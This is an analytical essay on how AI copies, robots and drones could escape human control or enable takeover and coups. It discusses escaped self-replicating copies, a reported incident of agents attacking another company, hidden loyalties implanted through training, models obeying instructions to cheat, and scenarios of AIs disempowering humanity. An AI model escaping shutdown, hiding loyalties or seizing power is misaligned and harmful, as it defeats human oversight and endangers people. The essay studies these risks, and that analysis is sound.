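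A government could remove several of these obstacles by sheltering the copies for its own purposes. It could provide land, electricity and soldiers, and other countries would have to risk a war to switch the copies off.

Karnofsky considers a different danger that could arise if people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips. A single escaped system would have a lot of hardware it could use and few rivals for it. He quotes Shulman's description of this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The 2026 chip shortage makes this less of a worry for now, because paying customers want almost all the available capacity. The danger would grow if supply overtook demand, or if governments ordered companies to stop using their AI systems but left the chips in place.

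He also expects warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. In his scenario, the world does not give up AI after scattered incidents, because AI is too useful. The response to the July incident fits that scenario so far, since OpenAI deactivated one model and companies went on deploying agents.

### When stopping costs too much

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could keep the off switch and still become unable to use it. They argue that institutions across the economy, the state and culture will serve people less as they come to need people less.

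If AI does the same work more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that replace them. Income then moves from workers to the owners of AI and hardware, and firms increasingly produce what those owners want. Once AI systems also manage the firms, few people may understand the business well enough to take back control of it.

Rulers have a reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content, because workers pay taxes, and soldiers, police and officials can strike or refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration and security would have less reason to look after its citizens, even if it still held elections.

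The cultural part of the argument is that AI could spread ideas whether or not they are good for people. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. That could change if AI systems write much of what people read, and also read and repeat one another's work. AI companions could influence what people value in the same way.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to correct. Workers might ask the government to protect their jobs, but a government that depends on revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen. AI systems might also have shaped the news that voters use to decide what to ask for. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers systemic because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. They use the word "enfeeblement" for people's growing dependence on AI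 for thinking they used to do themselves.

Enfeeblement makes a shutdown more disruptive. If AI did half of all work, a two-week halt would directly reduce a year's output by about 2 per cent. Governments accepted a loss of similar size in 2020, when they closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19 and world output fell by about 3 per cent. But a halt would be far more dangerous if hospitals, power grids and food deliveries depended on AI and nobody remembered how to run them without it. Gradual change might also never produce an emergency as obvious as a pandemic, so governments would have no clear time to order a halt.

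One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property, vote and get plenty of attention from politicians. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. These examples show that a state can serve people whose labour it does not need. However, Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries.

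Another reply is that obedient AI could be part of the remedy. Honest, capable AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would help with deception and ignorance, but it would not remove the competition. An honest adviser might correctly tell every firm that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its workers. If they all did so, the firms would together produce a result that few of their owners wanted. Preventing that would take laws or agreements that bind every firm.

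Slow change also gives people time to respond. Governments could track how much income goes to workers, reserve some decisions for humans, and require essential services to practise operating without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to expect human influence to weaken if nobody intervenes. Its argument that the loss would have to be permanent is weaker, since people who still had votes, property and control of the data centres might reverse the loss once the harm became clear.

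In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about how much power people should hand over to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

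According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process made up of many such tasks. A society could hand over hiring, lending, policing and budgeting to AI one at a time without ever deciding to let it govern.

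### When replication threatens control

A developer that has the only copy of the weights can withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, any ability to self-replicate that only closed models have today will reach open models within a year. Yet Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy no longer treats autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

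Once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, shutting down the copies depends mostly on controlling the hardware they run on. A cloud company can remove copies from its own machines in minutes if it knows they are there. If the copies are on thousands of privately owned machines, defenders would have to find each owner. Governments could make this easier by recording where the most powerful chips are, as they already do for nuclear materials.

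A delay in shutting the copies down does more harm if their population is growing. If ten copies double in number every month, there will be about 10,000 after ten months. If each copy leaves fewer than one lasting successor on average, the population shrinks, and a slow response does much less harm.

How difficult and disruptive it is to shut AI down depends on decisions that people make long before an emergency. A hospital that keeps trained staff and regularly practises working without AI can keep running after switching it off. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled both the weights and the chips, and it lost only a research model by shutting the agents down. The agents had already attacked another company by then. It would be much harder to stop a published model running on thousands of private machines for businesses that could not operate without it, even if the model did not try to escape.

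## From software to robots, drones and factories

Copies that people failed to shut down would still be software, so they would need machines, weapons or human helpers to use force. Machines take much longer to produce than copies. An owner with spare chips can start another million copies of a model almost at once, but building a million robots requires motors, batteries, sensors and metal parts for each one, and factories to assemble them.

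A robot's hardware cost, *h* in the earlier formula for the cost of each copy (*h* + *T*/*N*), has to include a body. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500, and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. If training cost $500 million and each body cost $20,000, a million robots would cost $20,500 each, and making ten million would lower that by only $450.

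Robots still have one advantage of software, because an update can give the whole fleet a skill that one robot has learned. Skills can also transfer between different robot bodies. Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours and coordinate several robots at once, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. An update can also give every robot the same fault, as happened with Waymo's cars on the freeways.

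### What AI can do with a body

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated G1 robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks, five times each, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

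Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal. These account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in about a third of its attempts at the other six tasks. Every other model also completed the walking task every time. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together put only five dishes in the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

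In the test, all ten scored attempts at a task started from copies of the same notes, so one robot's practice could in principle save thousands of others in a fleet from having to practice the task themselves.

Tests on real robots show similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models operated a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

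Progress has recently been very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of software designed specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

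How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Delay is also a problem. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, notes that language models think slowly and that internet connections add to the lag between commands. A two-second pause hardly matters when a robot is stacking a shelf, but it could give a soldier time to shoot the robot or get out of its way.

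The best-known trial in a working factory took place at Mercedes-Benz. It tested Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which Parada (2026) introduced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The trial, described in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), ran on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

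The companies called the trial a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that they did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. The meaning of 96 per cent also depends on what counts as an attempt. If it is the rate for a single bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten brackets without a mistake only about 66 per cent of the time. That could still be useful where a worker can correct errors, but a factory without people would need robots that notice and fix their own mistakes.

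### How many robots there are

Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robots. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000 from two other firms, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a still higher figure for China. The estimates are probably based on different definitions of a humanoid, but in all of them China makes the majority.

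Few of these robots do ordinary work. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that factories made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. But only about 10 per cent went into real-world use, and most of the rest served research, data collection or entertainment. All About Industries cites a lower count from the research firm Omdia, of 13,317 humanoids delivered in 2025.

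Industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble in one place, are far more numerous. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 and the United States almost 38,500. Although these fixed arms cannot fight, they can help to make robots that can, so these figures are a better guide to a country's ability to build a robot army than its stock of humanoids.

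The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it would take eight years to double. The world's capacity for running AI agents was doubling in less than six months. If both trends continued, software would soon be able to control far more machines than exist. The supply of robot bodies would then limit the size of a robot army for as long as people had to make them.

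### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones are the machines that have come closest to an army. Ukrainian officials put the country's output at about 2.2 million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. These often cost around $500, and a pilot steers each one into a target while watching through its camera. Russia makes them on a similar scale. The US Army, which had been buying about 50,000 drones a year, announced in November 2025 that it wanted at least a million within two to three years.

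Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Ukraine, a much poorer country than the United States, had built millions of these drones within about three years, largely from commercial parts. This is some of the best evidence that an army of machines could be built before humanoid robots are dexterous enough to do household chores.

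But people still do most of the fighting with these drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 used AI guidance. In most of those, a pilot chose the target and the software steered the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Both armies change their equipment every few months, so the share with AI guidance has almost certainly risen since.

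Armies have a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. Bondar found that autonomous navigation could increase the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It also lets one operator handle more drones. People still have to charge the drones, fit the explosives, carry them to the front and decide where to send them, and automating these jobs would take many more kinds of robot.

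### Robots that build robots

Production could increase much faster if robots built robots, because each new robot would add to the workforce. A human workforce takes decades to grow, which limits how many factories are worth building.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages of such growth.

1. AI directs human workers. People supply the hands while AI supplies the skill, the planning and the engineering. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.
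2. Robots replace the human hands. Fully autonomous factories make robots and more factories. With today's physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year, and it would speed up as the designs improved.
3. Tiny machines build things at the scale of molecules. The authors think these might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The estimate for the third stage is based partly on comparisons with living things. Bacteria can divide in less than an hour, so fast replication is physically possible. But nobody has built anything like a general-purpose molecular factory, and it is unclear how far the comparison with bacteria applies to manufacturing tanks.

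Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, worked out the speed of the second stage in another way. He started with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI could do all the cognitive work people do, and that robots could therefore do the physical work. He then used a formula from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

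The answer was that the machine economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If the machine economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because they make up a small part of total output.

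Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. Small differences in doubling time therefore greatly change how long that growth takes.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | From a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Growth in industrial robots in 2025, International Federation of Robotics | 80 years |
| 20 months | Binder, half of output reinvested | Nearly 17 years |
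| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar, first robot factories | 10 years |
| 3 months | Illustration of a later, faster stage | 2.5 years |

The first million humanoids would also take time to build. Makers were shipping about 50,000 a year in early 2026, according to IDC, and that number would have to double more than four times to reach a million. Binder's model of the transition is also slower than his headline figure suggests. In the model, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but the whole economy would still take several years to double.

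The scenario AI 2027 describes a much faster start. Superintelligent AI systems direct the conversion of car factories, which are making about a million humanoid robots a month within roughly a year. The scenario's inspiration is the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks. Ford's Willow Run plant was producing about one bomber an hour by 1944, three years after construction began. A million robots a month would be 12 million a year, or about 240 times the rate of early 2026. The factories would also have to convert roughly three times as fast as in wartime, when conversions took about three years, and they would be switching to a machine that nobody has yet mass-produced on that scale.

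### Mines, magnets and permits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology spreads only as fast as organisations, safety rules and laws can adapt to it. Other critics point to limits on physical supplies. The International Energy Agency found that new mines take more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier.

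The world probably has enough of most materials to build a billion humanoid robots. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 60 million tonnes. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, which at 1.5 tonnes each weigh more than twice as much. Powering the robots would be harder but possible. At 500 watts each, they would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's average electricity use in the mid-2020s.

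Specialised parts are a more serious obstacle. Compact robot motors usually contain strong rare-earth magnets. If each robot needed 2 kilograms of them, a billion robots would need 2 million tonnes, or roughly eight years of world production at mid-2020s levels. China makes about 90 per cent of these magnets. When it restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but such motors tend to be heavier or weaker. Every robot that runs its AI on board also needs a chip, so it competes with data centres for the same supplies.

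Binder answers several of these objections. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run short, but an economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double in size, though that would take closer to two years than one. If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, human workers could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. A state or country that banned the robots would lose business, and eventually military advantage, to one that allowed them.

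His reply about mines addresses cost better than delay. A shortage of a product that makes up a tiny share of the economy can still stop a factory if the product has no substitute, as happened with the magnets. Spending twice as much on a new mine doesn't open it in half the time, although companies can often expand existing mines sooner. He seems more convincing on regulation, because governments at war have repeatedly waived rules that they enforced in peacetime. Together, the objections suggest that the first few doublings would be slow. They give less reason to think that robots could never become numerous, and a government that wanted only a few million military robots could give them priority for the scarce parts.

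Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's output. That gap could tempt the leader to start a war or the rival to strike early, though it need not lead to war.

### Lanchester's law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out equations for how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose side A has *A* units, each of which knocks out *α* enemy units an hour, and side B has *B* units, each of which knocks out *β*. Then the two sides shrink at the rates

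d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the fight. If this quantity is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

A side that is outnumbered two to one needs four times the effectiveness per unit to fight to a draw. At three to one, it needs nine times. This is because the larger side has more guns firing and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 2,000 robots fought 1,000 equally effective soldiers, about 1,730 robots would be left once all the soldiers were dead. If the robots arrived in two separate groups of 1,000, the first group and the soldiers would destroy each other, leaving only the second 1,000. So even a large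 army gains a lot from good coordination, which might be easier for copies of one model than for people.

The law also explains the appeal of cheap weapons. For a fixed budget, doubling the price of each robot halves the number an army can buy, so each of the more expensive robots has to be four times as effective to make up for it. But humanoid robots are vastly outnumbered today. The world has roughly 20 million soldiers on active duty, about 400 for every humanoid that makers ship in a year. For a year's output of humanoids to match all those soldiers in one battle, each robot would have to be 160,000 times as effective as a soldier. No real army would face all the others at once, but the comparison shows how far production would have to rise before robots had the advantage in numbers.

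The square law assumes that every unit can find and fire at an enemy. In a narrow street or a trench, only a few can fight at a time, and the rest of a large army waits. If each side fires blindly into an area where the other is hiding, a bigger force also gives the enemy more to hit. In that case strength grows in proportion to numbers, and a side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent.

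The law fits Ukraine's drones poorly, because a drone that explodes on its target can't attack another. Such drones are more like shells than soldiers. If one in ten hits its target, a million drones produce 100,000 hits, and doubling the number of drones only doubles the hits.

Surprise can matter more than numbers or quality. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at several air bases. The drones would have had no chance in an open battle with the Russian air force. People did almost all of the preparation, which took a year and a half.

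Shared software adds a weakness that Lanchester did not have to consider. If defenders find a way to jam or confuse one robot, *α* may fall close to zero for the whole fleet at once, and squaring the fleet's size won't make up for that. But robots don't panic. Human armies usually retreat or surrender long before they have lost everyone, so equations that assume both sides fight to the last survivor may underestimate a force that never gives up.

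Lanchester's square law has a mixed record when tested against real battles. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that equations of this type could reproduce American losses on the island of Iwo Jima. Later researchers tried them on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes and found that neither the square law nor the simple proportional one fitted well. Lanchester's equations help explain why numbers matter, but they are a poor way to forecast who would win a war between people and machines.

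### Force without robots

AI systems might not need an army of their own if they could use weapons that already exist. Aircraft, missiles and air defences depend on software, and an attacker who hacked it might be able to disable them or turn some against their owners. But most weapons also need people to fuel, load and repair them. Governments keep many of the most dangerous ones off outside networks, and human crews have to carry out the orders to fire them.

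Breaking a system from a distance is usually easier than controlling it. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. Workers restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. An attack on many countries at once would stretch repair crews much further, particularly where companies had removed manual controls or dismissed the people who knew how to use them.

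The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario could do the physical work that software can't, as local allies did for the European conquerors of the Americas. Hired helpers need not know who is paying them. The drivers who carried Ukraine's drones into Russia reportedly did not know what was in their lorries.

Money can also buy machines. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would buy 50,000 humanoid robots at $30,000 each, around a year of world shipments at the early 2026 rate, or 3 million small drones at $500 each. Orders that large would attract attention from manufacturers and governments. A government or a large company could place them openly, but a secret buyer would have to spread them over many companies and several years.

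Economic pressure can work without weapons. China's restrictions on rare earths gave it leverage over much richer buyers of its magnets. In a deal that autumn, the United States cut some tariffs and China suspended some of its controls. An AI system, or a firm that owned many copies of one, might gain similar leverage by running payments, logistics or computing that a country could not quickly replace. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any device connected to the internet, which would let one operator threaten to shut down more kinds of equipment.

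### Who would keep the machines running

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the American research organisation RAND examined whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about, mostly because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable, but they could not rule it out. Killing 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

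The RAND researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim for it, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its purpose, and be able to survive without people to maintain it. Surviving without people is much harder than it sounds, because AI depends on human work at almost every point.

Data centres need constant maintenance. When Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train its Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the training in nearly every case, but somebody still had to replace the broken parts. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would have failed in less than seven years.

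The electricity would probably fail much sooner. Backup generators at data centres usually have enough fuel for a few days. After that, the site depends on power stations, pipelines and transmission lines that people operate and repair. Solar panels and batteries could keep a small site running for longer, but making new chips requires a supply chain of thousands of specialised companies. An AI system that killed the people in those companies would have to learn to do all their work before its existing hardware wore out.

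This need for upkeep is tied to the industrial explosion because an economy in which robots could mine the ore, make the chips and build more robots could also maintain itself. An AI system that ran such an economy would no longer need people. Before that point, an AI that exterminated humanity would also destroy itself. In the grimmer ending of AI 2027, the AI systems therefore leave people alive until 2030, by which time robots can run the economy without them.

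Dependence on human workers protects people much less from disempowerment than from extinction, because a ruler can force or pay people to work. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. They did not know how to run it, so they kept the Ukrainian staff at work under armed guard.

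## Machine armies commanded by a few people

The Russian troops who guarded the staff at Zaporizhzhia could have refused. A ruler can make engineers work at gunpoint only while other people are willing to hold the guns. David Hume thought in 1741 that every government depended on this kind of willingness. He wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards to follow him.

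Rulers depend on many people besides soldiers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full time to watch 16 million citizens, roughly one for every 180, and used even more informers. Governments also need tax officers, judges and television technicians. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, warn the intended victim or talk to a journalist.

If AI copies did these jobs and obeyed every order, a few people could rule without anyone else's consent, even if developers had solved AI misalignment.

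### When soldiers refused

On 19 August 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and other senior officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and sent tanks into Moscow. On paper they commanded nearly all the country's armed forces, but they needed people to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters had gathered. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was to lead the assault, expected a massacre and refused to attack. Some army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews switched sides to guard the building. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

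Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in a similar way in February 1986. After he claimed victory in a fraudulent election, two of his most senior defence officials rebelled, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through the crowd. Helicopter crews that Marcos had sent against the rebels landed in one of the camps and changed sides. He fled the country the next day.

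Civilians can have the same effect. In March 1920 a brigade of marines occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, while most of the regular army stood aside. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers held a general strike. He gave up within five days.

In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law, but his refusal did not save the protesters. The authorities replaced him and sent his army in, and a court later sent him to prison for five years. On the night of 3 June, troops shot their way through the streets towards Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people.

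The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers in a coup want to avoid fighting other soldiers, so they join whichever side they expect to win. A few visible refusals can therefore change what everyone else does, as they did in Moscow. In Beijing the government found a willing commander before that could happen. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded, so human soldiers are an unreliable defence against tyranny, but they are still a defence that machines could remove.

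Even partial automation would make human refusal less likely to stop a plan. Suppose a plan needs ten human units, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If obedient machines replace eight of the units, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models are more obedient than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to report die rolls or income for someone else. When explicitly told to cheat, the models complied more often than the people did. Very little was at stake, and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current model would fire on a crowd.

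### Three ways to use AI in a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar with Lukas Finnveden, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power and identifies three main dangers.

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a company's chief executive could openly have AI systems built to obey them personally. As these systems replaced soldiers and officials, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an illegal order.
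- **Hidden loyalty.** Somebody with access to a model's training could make it serve them secretly while it behaved normally for everyone else. If the army then adopted the model, its weapons would have a second commander. AI systems that helped to train later models could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons. If AI was also speeding up AI research, their lead over everyone else might grow within months.

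A model can have a hidden trait of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had trained it in deliberately, and serving one person's interests in every situation is much more complicated than reacting to a date.

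These dangers depend on mass copying to different degrees. Instilling a hidden loyalty takes only one training run, although copying then spreads it to every system that uses the weights. Someone with exclusive access might need only a few copies if one of them found a way into an opponent's command network. A coup may not need a large force either, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

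Having many AIs matters much more for keeping power than for seizing it, because a ruler without willing officials has to replace all of them. Surveillance is one part of their work that could take relatively little computing power. Each person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. For a country of 100 million people, that comes to about 2 trillion tokens a day, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI's models were writing each day in 2025, and reading a token takes less computation than writing one. Recording all those conversations would be harder than reading them.

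Such a system would also make many mistakes. If it judged 99 per cent of people correctly and the country had 100,000 active dissidents, it would identify 99,000 of them along with about a million people who had done nothing. No honest court could use such a list. A dictator might, but would still need people or machines to arrest everyone on it.

### Amodei on autonomous weapons

Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, while AI would have no such limits. One of his examples is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and coordinated across the world by a more powerful AI. He thinks this might be an unbeatable army, able to defeat any military and to suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. In March,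 according to Business Today (2026), he warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones.

Amodei also expects AI to help a ruler in other ways. It could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Personal AI agents could spend years shaping what their users believe. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise on diplomacy and strategy. If one country's armed forces controlled the whole "country of geniuses" and no other state had anything comparable, he thinks the others would be like mice at war with people.

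A ruler would have no reason to follow every citizen with a drone, because phones and street cameras already show where most people are. The ruler would need drones only for the few who resisted. Following everyone would also be less practical than it sounds, because a small drone flies for about half an hour. If it then needed an hour to recharge, a government would need three for each person, or 300 million for a country of 100 million people. That is more than 100 times what Ukraine made in 2024.

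Amodei wants democracies to have some of these tools. He writes that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. His main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He warns that AI tools need so few operators that an elected government could get round the safeguards that stop it from using its army against its own citizens, and that some of these safeguards are already eroding. The Decoder summarises his central demand as saying that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

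That rule is hard to apply to a drone swarm, since the same machines could defend a border or clear protesters from a square. The Decoder also notes that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, an American company that makes military software. Amodei had a commercial interest in democracies arming themselves with AI, but within weeks of publishing the essay his company was risking its military business over what limits to place on the use of AI.

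### The Maven system in the Iran war

No army had a force like Amodei's swarm by late 2026. Armed drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). AI has played a much larger part in choosing targets for people to attack.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank targets, find the unit best placed to hit each one, and suggest a weapon and a line of attack. Maven had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, and together they could review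 the damage reports after a strike and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to the White House. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of these strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March.

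Officers are supposed to review every target, but critics fear that the review is becoming a formality. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Checking each one for an hour would have taken 125 people, each working an eight-hour shift. The Pentagon could easily have found that many, so the software's pace would be a poor excuse for skipping the checks.

On the first day, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. AI's role is still only alleged. Some press reports, citing officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Other officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for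 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. The school had once been part of a military base, and the intelligence maps did not show that it had become civilian. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

Maven reduces the number of people who have to think about a strike, but people still approve it and others launch the weapon, and either group could refuse. The war also gives some reason to doubt that faster killing leads to control. By July the American commander reportedly had few targets left to hit, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. No AI system has attempted to occupy a country, which is a different task from bombing it.

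### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following timeline from a court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

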